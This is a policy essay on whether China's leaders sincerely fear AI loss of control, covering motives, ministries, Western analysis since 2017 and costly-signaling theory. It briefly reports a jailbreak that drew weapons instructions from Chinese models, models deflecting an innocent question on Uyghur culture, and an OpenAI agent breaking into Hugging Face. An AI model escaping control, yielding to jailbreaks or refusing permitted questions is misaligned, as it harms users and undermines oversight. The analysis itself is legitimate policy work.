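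McGuire was well placed to know what happened, but he also wants tighter controls, and others explain the failure differently. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame a mismatch between the delegations' political and technical members. Mark Beall, one of the American researchers who went to China in 2026 to make the case about loss of control, argued in Townhall (2026) that the meeting produced nothing because there was "no leverage".

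Chinese officials also make this complaint outside bilateral safety talks. In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for global guidance of AI and criticized American curbs on sharing technology, according to PBS's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*. Since Chinese officials object to the controls almost everywhere, outsiders can't infer from the objection why they came to Geneva. An offer to trade safety commitments for chips would be better evidence of their motive, as would a Chinese walkout from talks that excluded chips. McGuire wants Washington to insist on excluding chips from talks, and MacCarthy and Schonander, who are friendlier to cooperation, also want export controls off the table. If Beijing kept attending such talks and sent engineers, getting chips would look like a much less important motive.

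McGuire would combine these talks with "maximum pressure", closing the loopholes through which Chinese companies still get American chips or computing power. He thinks China will bargain seriously only when it has lost hope of catching up and fears that the Americans would detect and punish cheating. This is in some tension with his claim that fear of falling behind makes Beijing unwilling to accept limits, because his policy would increase that fear for as long as Chinese leaders still thought they could close the gap.

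### Censorship under the name of safety

In July 2025 Colville tested three Chinese models to see what "safety" meant in practice: Zhipu's GLM-4.5, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-R1-0528. Each came from a company that had signed the December 2024 safety pledge or helped draft the CAC's safety standards. He wrote in China Media Project that sample questions sold as a supplement to the standards treated efforts to preserve the culture of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China, as a threat to national unity. So he asked the models, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programmes.

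GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek named no programmes and gave stock statements that the government was working hard to preserve every ethnic group's culture. Qwen3 recommended some programmes but also promoted government initiatives and advised appreciating Uyghur culture "within the boundary of maintaining national unity and social harmony". When asked about Taiwan's democratization, Zhipu's model answered that there was "no such thing".

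Colville's test shows that models from companies active in AI safety discussions can treat an innocent question as dangerous. It doesn't show how often they do so, because Colville reports only one question put to all three models and another put to one of them. Wong and Fedasiuk describe rules that would produce such behaviour. Under the TC260-003 standard, developers must sample 4,000 items from each source of training data and reject the source if more than 5% of them contain "illegal and negative" information. Developers must also suspend users who repeatedly try to get forbidden answers.

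In his later article, Colville compared this strictness with the models' handling of weapons. His team got accurate instructions for making fentanyl, anthrax and explosives from DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, using a trick that people had played on ChatGPT three years earlier. OpenAI closed the team's accounts after a single attempt. The result is alarming, but it doesn't prove that Chinese companies restrict political answers more tightly than weapons instructions. The team needed a trick to get the weapons instructions, whereas Colville had asked about Uyghurs directly, and he doesn't report trying the trick on the political questions.

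The Party regards dissent as a threat to the state, so it may sincerely treat dissent, like pathogens, as a matter of *anquan* (safety or security). Critics who say Beijing wants to make censorship respectable are concerned with what it does abroad. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2025), in *China’s AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression*, say that China is already exporting its governance model. Wong and Fedasiuk point to joint AI standards announced with Laos and Cambodia and to work on translating Chinese technical standards for Southeast Asia. They warn that if more countries copied Chinese rules, American companies would have to censor their models, build separate versions or leave. Wong and Fedasiuk don't name a country that has adopted China's audits of training data, so their warning is mostly a forecast for now.

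Some critics think Xi's calls for human control of AI are also about political control. Chatham House takes "human control" to mean, in effect, control by Party bodies such as the CAC. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies agrees in the DigiChina forum that political control is one of several meanings "controllability" has had in Chinese policy. But she notes that Xi's July 2026 speech used a different term, "loss of control" (失控), which he was not known to have applied specifically to AI before. She thinks it probably refers to AI systems that misbehave.

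### From mixed motives to insincerity

Of the four motives, the wish for standing has the best support and the plan to slow America has the weakest. Proving all four would not show that China's leaders are unafraid of catastrophic AI risk. China makes most of the world's solar panels and profits when other countries worry about the climate, but its policymakers can still believe that the climate is warming. Similarly, the official commentary on winning foreign trust shows that Beijing expects safety to sell Chinese AI, but the safety work may still be good.

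These motives give China reason to talk about safety whether or not it is sincere, so its statements shouldn't change an observer's opinion. Many critics instead take the motives as a sign of insincerity, which the evidence doesn't justify. The timing doesn't settle the question either. Lu observes that Chinese officials have paid more attention to safety as their models have improved, but better models give China both more to fear and more to sell. Lu leaves open whether the change is "strategic or opportunistic".

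Critics reasonably reply that a state with mixed motives will defect once it stops benefiting from an agreement. The free-market R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* gives two precedents. Japan left the Washington naval treaty system in 1934 and built warships freely, after the other signatories had spent years planning their fleets around its limits. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly built one of the largest such programmes in history. AI would be harder to monitor than battleships, and a government with a record of concealing accidents might also conceal violations. The institute therefore recommends talking to China but signing nothing binding.

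The precedents are a strong argument against an agreement that nobody can check. They would apply almost as well to a government that signed sincerely, since it could later change its mind. The institute's argument doesn't depend on what Chinese leaders believe about AI. Beall accepts the distrust but draws a different conclusion, writing that a mutual threat "holds strong even when there is no trust". But he asked the two presidents only to acknowledge the shared risk and name officials to work on coordination, so China would have few commitments to break.

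Beijing's commitment to safety is tested when safety conflicts with advantage. Colville's example is open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and modify. Releasing them wins China users and influence, but also makes them available to criminals. In late 2025 he thought Beijing was too committed to openness to reverse course, and predicted "China first, not safety first". Since then, Chinese agencies have reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download their models. Restrictions would reduce the popularity that China's diplomacy depends on. Arcesati can't tell whether the officials fear dangerous models or the loss of valuable know-how. It would help to know which models they wanted to restrict, and whether Chinese users could still download them.

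## The case that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but ranks other dangers higher

The different-priorities reading holds that Beijing really does fear losing control of AI but puts political security and growth first. If so, officials would accept safety measures that barely interfere with those two goals and refuse measures that seriously interfere with them. This would explain how Beijing can sound like a partner one week and a rival the next while being sincere both times.

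Lee uses the idea to explain an apparent contradiction in the September 2026 summit. Before the talks, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. He had also called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China. Although he had sided with Beijing against restraint, the two governments agreed to manage AI risks together. Lee thinks this seems contradictory only to people who assume that both countries are having the same debate.

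### Control against speed

In Lee's account, Americans argue about safety and speed. They ask what a new model might do, whether it could escape oversight, and how much evidence developers should need before releasing it. The main Chinese argument is about speed and control, meaning the Party's command over information, data and social order. In that argument, speed includes how quickly people and businesses adopt AI as well as how quickly laboratories improve it.

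A chatbot with no dangerous abilities that discussed Chinese politics freely would alarm officials in Beijing but hardly interest an American safety tester. Lee's main evidence that Beijing ranks other dangers above catastrophic AI risk is the essay in which Chen Yixin, the state security minister, puts political security first and proposes stronger Party leadership rather than slower development.

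Lee compares two somewhat different kinds of debate, since the American one is largely among companies, researchers and their critics, while the Chinese one takes place mostly inside the state. The two governments are more alike. After the summit Trump said he still intended to outpace China, so Washington, like Beijing, wants fast development and will discuss risks as long as doing so doesn't slow development. The clearest remaining difference is the Party's fear that AI could weaken its rule.

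### The ministries on each side

Lee maps the debate, "imperfectly", onto the Chinese bureaucracy:

| Main concern | Main bodies | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Political control | Ministry of State Security, CAC | Counter political threats; run content rules, algorithm filings and security assessments |
| Speed of adoption | National Development and Reform Commission, Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, local governments | Carry out the "AI+" initiative; build computing centres |
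| Frontier risk | Ministry of Science and Technology (in part), Shanghai AI Laboratory, academics | Help write ethics-review rules; test models; advise officials |

The frontier-risk group has much less power than the other two. The Shanghai laboratory has published a framework of "yellow lines" and "red lines" for dangerous abilities, but unlike the CAC, it can't make other developers follow its rules.

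This group gained its own organization in February 2025, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, the state-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks in countries such as Britain. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) treats its launch as an important sign of where Chinese thinking is going. Its Chinese name translates literally as "AI Development and Safety Research Network". Putting development first is only weak evidence of priorities, since Chinese officials routinely pair the two words in that order.

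The map also makes the groups look more separate than they are. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which warns about loss of control, came through the control bureaucracy. The planners have started to talk about safety too. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Chinese officials have announced plans for legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI. Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission added that no single company, industry or country could tackle AI safety alone. A planner can say this without committing to anything, but it suggests that the frontier-risk community's ideas can spread beyond its formal authority.

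The Party centre, not the ministries, makes the final decisions. An analyst told China Media Project in 2024 that the leadership had once seen AI governance mainly as managing public opinion, which it could leave to the CAC, but now saw it as a matter of national power. If the analyst is right, the balance between ministries could change quickly once the Party centre changed its mind. The best evidence that the frontier-risk group is weak would be a case where it tried to stop a dangerous model and a stronger ministry overruled it.

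### What the adoption targets measure

The AI+ initiative from the State Council, China's cabinet, aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach adoption of over 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These targets measure how widely the technology spreads, not how capable the models are. Measured progress also depends heavily on whether officials count the share of people, businesses or devices. A basic phone assistant might help meet the target as much as an agent that runs part of a factory.

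Sheehan told Thompson that Xi thinks AI can improve a huge number of industries, and that it is now "far and away" the technology Chinese leaders care most about. According to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), local governments offer AI businesses funding and cheaper rent, and the latest Five-Year Plan makes putting AI to use one of the country's main development strategies.

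AI+ could make some limits easier for China to accept, although people usually cite it as a reason to expect China to refuse them. China could get far towards 90% adoption with models that already exist, so a pause on training more powerful ones would do less damage to the plan than to an American industry built on reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. But a pause would also preserve the American lead. Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia told reporters that Beijing was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, because it sees AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and has spent years narrowing the gap.

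The targets do conflict with caution about agents, because the more tasks offices and factories hand to AI agents, the more often an agent will do something nobody intended. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment says that Chinese regulators have shifted their attention this year from the content AI generates to the actions it takes. One would expect that shift from a government trying to spread agents quickly without letting them cause trouble.

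### Why the warnings seem remote

Many people in China find doomsday warnings remote and distinctly Western, Lily Kuo reported in a September 2026 article carried by The Straits Times. One reason is confidence that the state, which already regulates AI strictly, could shut down a rogue system. Another, in Kuo's account, is a cultural tendency to see AI as part of nature rather than as a destructive force. She also found scepticism about American warnings and American calls to cooperate on safety.

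The cultural explanation is the weakest of these. AI Frontiers examined Chinese online coverage of four Western essays that predict superintelligence within a few years, including *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*. The Chinese summaries were often urgent and treated the essays as credible, so the ideas evidently make sense to Chinese readers, though the summaries tended to avoid US-China competition and the Party's power. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) reported that policymakers and the public were both highly optimistic about AI, but Wang's caution about inferring consent from a controlled debate applies here too.

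Expectations about the technology probably explain more. Sheehan says that Americans fit every new result into a story about how close AGI is, whereas China's political leaders look at each result "without the conclusion in mind". Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that Chinese researchers tend to expect human-level AI to come gradually, through robots and contact with the physical world. People who expect gradual progress have less reason to fear a sudden intelligence explosion in a data centre, and can more easily believe there will be time to intervene.

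But these expectations may not last. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in a closed meeting in May 2026 that he was devoted to building AGI. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs. His impression is that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, who calls himself an outlier, also thinks Chinese companies are more serious about AGI than most people believe. He adds that they see American laboratories as doing the hard work on alignment and security, and expect to "piggyback" on it. That would give them another reason to rank the danger low, even if they believe it is real.

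Some Chinese developers are alarmed instead about who will control AI. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, describes a blog post by the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu that went viral in September. Liu writes kernels, the low-level code that makes chips run efficiently, and expects AI to match him at it within a year. He says he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", since other companies would build the models anyway. He fears that a few companies, above all Anthropic, will keep the best AI for themselves, and he wants to make it cheap and open to everyone. A Western safety researcher might share his dismay about the race but still think it dangerous to give everyone access to the best AI.

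### Misuse and disorder as common ground

If Beijing fears social disorder more than extinction, outsiders who want its cooperation could start with the threat of disorder. Thorbecke (2026), in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, argues that the two countries should work together on the threats they can already agree on, and gives a recent example. Researchers at Calif, a security company in California, used AI tools to build an attack on WeChat, the app more than a billion people use to talk, pay and run businesses. The attack could take over an account in seconds, while the victim saw only an incoming call from someone on their contact list. Calif told WeChat's owner, Tencent, whose engineers quickly fixed the flaws.

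Thorbecke takes the episode as proof that Americans and Chinese can share information about AI risks without slowing development. The episode is encouraging but was an easy case. One private company reported a bug to another that badly wanted to fix it, and neither government had to approve an agreement or reveal anything about its own hackers.

A shared fear of disorder is also a weaker basis for cooperation than a shared fear of misuse. Both governments would want to stop a fake video that could set off a bank run, but the Party may also see a genuine video of a protest as a threat to public order, and Washington could hardly help suppress that. Some of the threats Chen fears, such as cyberattacks using American models, come from the country Thorbecke wants China to work with.

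### Three predictions

The different-priorities reading leads to three predictions:

1. Beijing will agree to share information about incidents and to cooperate against misuse.
2. It will refuse to slow AI development.
3. It will change course quickly if a serious AI accident happens in China.

The first two do little by themselves to show which reading is right, because people who see China as a partner also expect the first and people who see it as a rival also expect the second. Lee also wrote after the September summit, and so was explaining the incident channel rather than predicting it. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and Bessent said that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Neither leader agreed to slow down. The result fits the prediction, but it also fits the view that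 Beijing signs whatever requires it to give up nothing.

How Beijing uses the incident channel will be more revealing. If it wanted only the appearance of cooperation, it would neglect the channel. If it feared losing control of AI, it would report its own near misses, including embarrassing ones. If it put political control first, it would probably use the channel when a foreign AI threatened Chinese systems and hesitate when the failure was its own.

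The third prediction is the most distinctive because of its reasoning. An accident in China would turn loss of control into a problem of public order, which is already near the top of the Party's priorities, so Chinese leaders could act on it without adopting Western priorities. An accident abroad should matter much less, and so far that seems right. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Chinese drafters described such an escape in a voluntary framework, well short of a binding rule.

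The best precedent is Chinese climate policy, whose history Chan recounts. China helped found the UN's climate science panel in 1988 but resisted binding commitments for years, and some commentators called global warming a Western plot to hold back China's growth. Then twelve government agencies spent four years studying the effects on China itself. Their 2006 report found that climate change was already threatening the country's food security. By 2011 Beijing had made clean technology a core part of its Five-Year Plan. Chan argues that Chinese leaders could come to take large-scale AI risks seriously in the same way, once they see those risks as a domestic problem.

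Chan's history supports the idea that Beijing gives a danger higher priority once it sees it as China's own problem, but it gives less support to the prediction that this change will be rapid. Beijing moved over several years, after a study rather than a single disaster. It also stood to gain energy security and a large export industry from clean technology, and it would gain nothing similar from limiting frontier AI.

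Rapid change might also fall well short of what Western safety advocates want. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes a fictional scenario in which Zhipu releases a model called GLM 6 whose abilities alarm the Party. Beijing responds by tightening its licensing to test models for hacking ability as well as political content. Chinese companies would find it harder to release dangerous models but could keep building them.

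### Can any evidence count against it?

Critics can object that the different-priorities reading fits almost anything China does. Its supporters can take a new safety rule as evidence that Beijing's concern is real, and the lack of one as evidence that the concern ranks low. They could cite the *Qiushi* warning in November as proof of concern and the absence of any call to slow down as proof of the ranking.

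The objection is fair against the loose version of this reading, which says only that Beijing cares less about AI risk than about other things. Most governments could say the same. A ranking also doesn't determine what a government will do, because a leader who puts growth first might still give up a little growth to avoid a large risk. An agreement depends on how much Beijing would give up to reduce AI risk, which can't be inferred from the ranking alone.

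Evidence could disprove a stricter version of this claim. It would be wrong if Beijing held back a leading Chinese model, at a real sacrifice, because developers couldn't reliably control it, even though the model posed no political problem and no accident had happened. That would suggest Beijing ranks the fear of losing control higher than Lee thinks. The claim would also be wrong if an AI system did serious damage in China and the government only censored the news and punished the engineers, since that would suggest the fear ranks lower than Lee thinks.

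The planned AI law may be an earlier test. If it lets regulators block a model whose developer can't show how to stop it, even when the delay hurts adoption, the frontier-risk community will gain a power that only the censors have had until now.

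## How Western judgments changed from 2017 to 2026

The three readings took shape late. When Western analysts began writing about Chinese AI policy in 2017, most wanted to know whether China would overtake the United States, and few asked whether its leaders feared losing control of the technology. Their judgments have changed considerably since then. Some shifts followed changes in China, while others came from analysts reading older Chinese documents for the first time or from changes in what Americans wanted to find out.

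### A plan to lead the world

On 20 July 2017 the State Council released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set targets up to 2030. The Diplomat's *China's Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2017) described it as an "ambitious agenda for China to lead the world in AI" and highlighted its goal of a "first-mover advantage".

The specialists who translated the plan were more skeptical of it. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre compared the plan to a list for Santa because it had many wishes and few ways to achieve them. He thought it was wrong to see the plan only as "a Chinese ploy for world domination", because the planners cared most about domestic problems, such as the cost of healthcare for an ageing population. In the same brief, Elsa Kania thought China might surpass the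 United States.

The translators gave safety a few sentences in their brief. They noted that the planners wanted "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI, and called the attention to law and ethics "uncommonly foresighted". But they had translated *anquan* as "security" throughout the plan's section on AI safety. Wei Dai, a reader, noticed this when fortyeridania (2017) posted the brief on the forum LessWrong. In Dai's own translation, the section begins "Establish an AI safety supervision and evaluation system" and calls for early warning of dangers and tests of how risky and how interpretable AI systems are.

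Dai also puzzled over a phrase that the translators rendered as "robot alienation". The original phrase uses the Chinese term for Marx's theory of alienation, and Dai guessed that it meant robots developing values alien to ours. Another reader passed on a friend's guess that it meant people becoming alienated after losing their jobs to robots. The planners named employment as their short-term concern and social ethics as their long-term one, so the plan is weak evidence that officials feared loss of control in 2017.

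In *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), Jeffrey Ding, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, listed four myths about Chinese AI, including the claim that people in China hardly discussed its safety and ethics. He drew on Chinese texts he had translated himself, industry statistics, and conversations with people who had advised Chinese companies and institutions. His main evidence on safety was a 2017 book by researchers at Tencent and a government think tank. They discussed the Asilomar principles, a Western set of guidelines for beneficial AI, and called for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells".

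Ding also found little Chinese contact with Western safety work. Of more than 150 people at the 2017 Asilomar conference, one worked at a Chinese institution, as did three of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who had signed an open letter against autonomous weapons. These figures measure participation in Western circles, which is a poor proxy for who was worried. Ding could show that a debate existed, but he had little evidence of how far it reached officials. The Tencent book also calls for China to go from follower to leader in AI ethics and regulation, an early version of the motive that critics now stress.

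### Arms races and a contest to win

In the second half of 2018 Gregory Allen went to China four times and met diplomats, heads of military AI research, think-tank scholars and company executives. He reported in CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019) that many of them feared an AI arms race. One official told him that AI "will lower the threshold of military action", because states that risk fewer soldiers may attack more readily. Fu Ying, a senior legislator and former diplomat, publicly urged countries to cooperate to "preemptively prevent the threat of AI".

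Meanwhile China was developing and exporting armed drones with growing autonomy. Allen didn't take this as proof of insincerity, since states have often lamented arms races while taking part in them. He was more suspicious of a 2018 paper in which Beijing backed a UN ban on lethal autonomous weapons but defined them so narrowly that the ban would have been useless.

Few Western analysts had as much access as Allen, but he gained it largely through conferences on diplomacy, security and investment. The people he met there talked mostly about the risk that states might start wars by accident. He barely mentioned the Chinese computer scientists who worried about machines escaping control. He admitted that any generalisation about so large a leadership was "inherently presumptuous".

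Two years later the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a bipartisan body of 15 technologists, executives, academics and security professionals, treated the subject as a contest. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, its leaders, Schmidt and Work, called China an "AI peer in many areas" and wrote that America must win. The commissioners were sceptical of Chinese intentions. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, they wrote that Russian or Chinese commitments to ban autonomous weapons "likely would be empty ones". They also found it unclear whether either country shared American worries about letting AI launch nuclear weapons, and reported that Chinese participants in Track II dialogues had hesitated to promise that humans would always make that decision.

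Much of the commission's case about China rested on a lack of public documents. Beijing had published nothing like the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and the commissioners wrote that China's procedures for reviewing such weapons were secret, "if they exist at all". Secrecy is a reason for caution, but a government with strict procedures might also keep them secret. The commissioners still wanted talks with Beijing. NSCAI's summary of the chapter cites increasing evidence of Chinese interest in formal talks on military AI, and the commissioners thought a pledge on nuclear launch could calm both sides even if nobody could verify it.

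Like Allen, the commissioners judged China's attitude to AI risk mainly by its attitude to weapons. The science ministry committee called for human control later in 2021, in an ethics document that an analyst of military policy could easily have missed.

### Looking for Chinese safety work

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and within months the danger of advanced AI had become a mainstream topic in the West. Concordia AI, then called Concordia Consulting, published its first survey of Chinese safety work in October 2023, just before Britain's AI Safety Summit, where its chief executive gave copies to other attendees. According to the executive summary, reprinted in *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, frontier risk was a common topic among Chinese experts that year, after a handful had raised it as early as 2016. At least 13 notable Chinese laboratories had published safety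 research in the previous 12 months.

Concordia was cautious in judging the state. It found that regulators had built tools, such as an algorithm registry and security reviews, that they could use against frontier risks but had not. Chinese laboratories mostly tested their models for truthfulness and toxic language, and did not report testing them for dangerous abilities. Polling was old and sparse, though one poll suggested that the Chinese public and AI scholars saw existential risks in AGI and still wanted it built. Concordia's report drew on far more Chinese material than its predecessors had, but almost none of it could show what the top leaders believed.

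Ten months later Sheehan went further, arguing that concern had started to spread from the scientists to top policy circles. He discounted China's signature on the declaration at the British summit, which had impressed others, because it imposed no new requirements and Beijing had also attended for fear of being excluded from international rule-making. He also recorded disagreement among the experts. At the World AI Conference in July 2024, Andrew Yao and Zhou Bowen called for research to shift urgently towards safety, while Wen Gao, who had co-written the 2021 warning about an intelligence explosion, described AGI as a distant possibility.

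Sheehan's account of the leadership's views relied heavily on one clause of the Third Plenum decision and on official commentaries that he said gave mixed signals. His title, *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, is stronger than that evidence supports. Ding had also become more positive. He told Sixth Tone that there had been "substantial progress" on the risks of more powerful AI, and gave laboratories and researchers much of the credit.

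### DeepSeek and after

In mid-2024 Sihao Huang, a policy fellow at the research organisation RAND, told 80,000 Hours that Chinese language models were about a year and a half to two years behind. He said it was an open question whether they could keep following at that pace, because Chinese companies lacked computing power. He credited American export controls with opening a gap that let the United States slow down and regulate its own AI without worrying about China.

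In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best public model on tests of mathematics and coding. Chip stocks plunged, and Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry. Most of the reaction concerned China's capability, and R1 revealed nothing new about what Xi feared. Before R1, Americans who thought China was two years behind had little reason to worry about misjudging its intentions. Now such a mistake looked more dangerous, so the question of what China intended became more urgent.

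Specialists in Chinese policy kept working on the older question. In June 2025 the Carnegie Endowment published its study of the newly founded CnAISDA. By 2026 few careful writers denied that influential people in China discuss AI catastrophe. McGuire, Lee, and Knight and Singer disagree about how highly China's leaders rank the danger and what they would give up to reduce it, a narrower dispute than the one Ding entered in 2018. Some of these judgments are already out of date, because McGuire wrote before Xi spoke of loss of control in July and all of them wrote before the *Qiushi* warning in November.

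### Three causes, checked against the dates

If new translations were driving Western opinion, it should have shifted when older documents became available in English. Some were translated years after they were written. CSET's translation of the May 2016 plan *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* gives an exchange rate from September 2022. Concordia's 2023 survey also drew attention to two older white papers. In 2018, a Chinese standards institute wrote that AI systems which "may constitute threats to humans" must be regulated. In 2019, the standards committee TC260 worried that autonomous algorithms might improve themselves. Some of the concern that Westerners discovered in 2023 therefore predated ChatGPT.

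But translators worked fast on documents they considered important. Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017), in *Full Translation*, translated the whole 2017 plan into English within 12 days of its release. Since 2024, TC260 has issued official English versions of its safety framework. Translation therefore helps to explain the change of 2023 but explains little of what came later.

The case that Americans were looking for different things is strongest for the early years. Allen quoted the same 2018 white paper for its admission that China lagged behind developed countries. He cited translated excerpts, so he may never have seen the warning about threats to humans, but someone had chosen which excerpts to translate. The heading that Dai retranslated in 2017 is very similar to the Third Plenum clause that Sheehan examined in 2024. Creemers and his colleagues mentioned the heading in passing,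 while Sheehan built much of an article around the clause. The clause deserved more attention because a Third Plenum decision outranks a State Council plan, but that doesn't fully explain the difference in interest.

US politics explains less of the change in Western analysts' judgments after 2024. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" international bodies' efforts at central control of AI, according to *AI Safety in China #23*. Several analysts still found more Chinese concern about AI safety. If they had followed the politics, they would have lost interest in it or stopped finding any.

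The best evidence that China itself changed comes from Concordia AI's reports on two Chinese conferences held less than a year apart. In late 2025, Concordia noted in *AI Safety in China #24* that official accounts of the main sessions at the state-run World Internet Conference barely mentioned AI. It concluded that experts were driving the discussion of frontier risk there, and "not yet" the top political leadership. In July 2026, Concordia reported live that Xi had attended the World AI Conference for the first time and raised loss of control in his speech. Neither translation nor American politics can explain the difference, though some contrast was to be expected because the two conferences have different subjects.

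The change in Western judgments in 2023 is the hardest to explain. In the same few months, ChatGPT both alarmed Chinese scientists and prompted Westerners to look for signs of that alarm, so the two effects can't be separated by their timing.

### How the predictions did

| Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Creemers and colleagues, 2017: private companies will make China a leader in several AI applications by 2030 | Right, and early |
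| Allen for CNAS, 2019: China will at least narrow the chip gap within five years, absent a major change in US policy | No fair test, because Washington imposed sweeping chip controls in 2022 |
| NSCAI, 2021: a Chinese promise to ban autonomous weapons would probably be empty | Untested, because China has joined no such ban |
| Huang in 80,000 Hours, 2024: China may struggle to keep within two years | The gap shrank to months |
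| Sheehan, 2024: binding agreements on frontier AI are a long shot | Right so far |

The *Final Report Executive Summary* also said that China could surpass the United States in AI within a decade "if current trends do not change". It hasn't done so, but the decade has more than four years left. The commissioners' doubts about nuclear weapons have held up less well. After the 2024 joint statement on human control, the hesitation of Chinese participants in Track II dialogues looks like a poor guide to what their government would accept, although nobody outside China can check whether its forces comply with the statement.

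The best early forecast of China's safety rules came from the Chinese government. Ding reported that the State Council wanted initial AI laws, ethical norms and safety assessment by 2025. China did have binding AI regulations by then, but they dealt mainly with content rather than the control of dangerous models.

Sheehan said in 2024 that a Chinese AI safety institute would be a strong signal, and that its mission, leadership and powers would show the government's priorities. CnAISDA appeared six months later, but as a research network without the CAC's power to keep a model off the market.

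## Which Chinese actions count as evidence of concern

The launch of CnAISDA is weak evidence of how worried Beijing is, because a government might found such a body out of fear of AI or to gain a seat at foreign meetings. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, suspected that the second motive mattered more. They found that the association mainly represents China abroad. It doesn't test models itself or place binding safety requirements on Chinese developers, although some of its members run their own tests.

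Much of the other evidence in this debate has the same defect, since sincere fear could explain it but so could other motives. Political scientists have studied a version of this problem for decades, mostly to explain how governments can make threats that others believe.

### Four ways to pay for credibility

A bluffing leader can use the same words as a sincere one. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways for the sincere leader to stand out. One is to sink costs by doing something expensive in advance, such as mobilising troops. The other is to tie hands by making a public commitment that people at home would punish the leader for abandoning. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, because the loss would be too great for someone who doesn't intend to follow through.

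Showing concern about AI is harder than making a threat. A leader who really will fight loses nothing by publicly promising to, because they will keep the promise. But a government that delayed an AI model to prove it was worried would lose months of progress even if its worry was sincere. Worried governments therefore have good reason not to send this signal, and outsiders should read less into its absence. A country that is behind also has a special motive to look harmless until it catches up, which makes its assurances less informative when they require no sacrifice.

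*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) points out that Fearon's two signals differ in when the sender bears the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Combining these features in every possible way gives four kinds of signal, two of them new. Installment costs are fixed costs that fall in the future, like the cost of running a nuclear base in an ally's territory after building it. Reducible costs fall at once, but the sender can recover them by keeping its word.

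Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The table lists some of their examples, each beside the nearest Chinese case.

| Signal | When the sender pays | Example in *Decoding Intentions* | Nearest Chinese case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only for breaking the promise | Public commitments to test AI models | Xi's calls for human control of AI |
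| Sunk costs | At once, whatever happens next | Licensing and registration of algorithms | The CAC's model filings and algorithm registry |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever happens next | Continuing verification; accounting for chips in data centres | None publicly known for frontier risk |
| Reducible costs | At once, but recoverable | Investment in models that people can interpret | Moonshot's filtering of its training data |

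Xi's calls for human control constrain him very little. He faces no voters, although senior Party officials might think less of him if he broke his word. More importantly, nobody could tell whether he had broken it, because he has never said what would count as losing control. A promise to bar from the market any model that failed a particular test would constrain him much more.

Imbrie and his colleagues list licensing and registration as sunk-cost signals. China has required its companies to register algorithms and file chatbots for years, and compliance is expensive. But a government that feared only political dissent would have imposed the same requirements, so they are weak evidence that China is concerned about loss of control.

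The same goes for the test questions that Chinese developers must refresh every month. This recurring work is a kind of installment cost, but the questions mostly serve content control. China might take on an installment cost aimed at frontier risk by letting inspectors count the chips in its data centres every year. Quek points out that a sender can stop bearing such costs, so even a promise of inspections might need a penalty for breaking it.

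Quek also ran experiments on which signals people believe. Sunk, tied-hands and installment costs made a signal more credible only when they were high, while reducible costs helped even when low. So a Chinese government that wanted to reassure foreigners at low cost might do best with safety investments that it expected to earn back. But the experiments measure what persuades people, and a persuasive signal may not be good evidence.

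### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows how much difference the choice of evidence can make. The numbers here are purely illustrative. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 40% chance that China is serious, meaning that its leaders would give up something substantial to reduce the risk of losing control of AI. China then signs an international declaration on AI safety. The observer thinks a serious government would sign with probability 0.95 and an unserious one with probability 0.80. The new belief is:

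(0.40 × 0.95) ÷ (0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.80) = 0.38 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 44%

The signature hardly matters, because almost any government would have signed. Now suppose that Beijing delays a flagship Chinese model after it fails a safety test. The same calculation gives a very different result:

| What the observer sees | Probability if serious | Probability if not serious | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
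| China signs a declaration | 0.95 | 0.80 | 44% |
| China delays a flagship model after a failed test | 0.30 | 0.03 | 87% |
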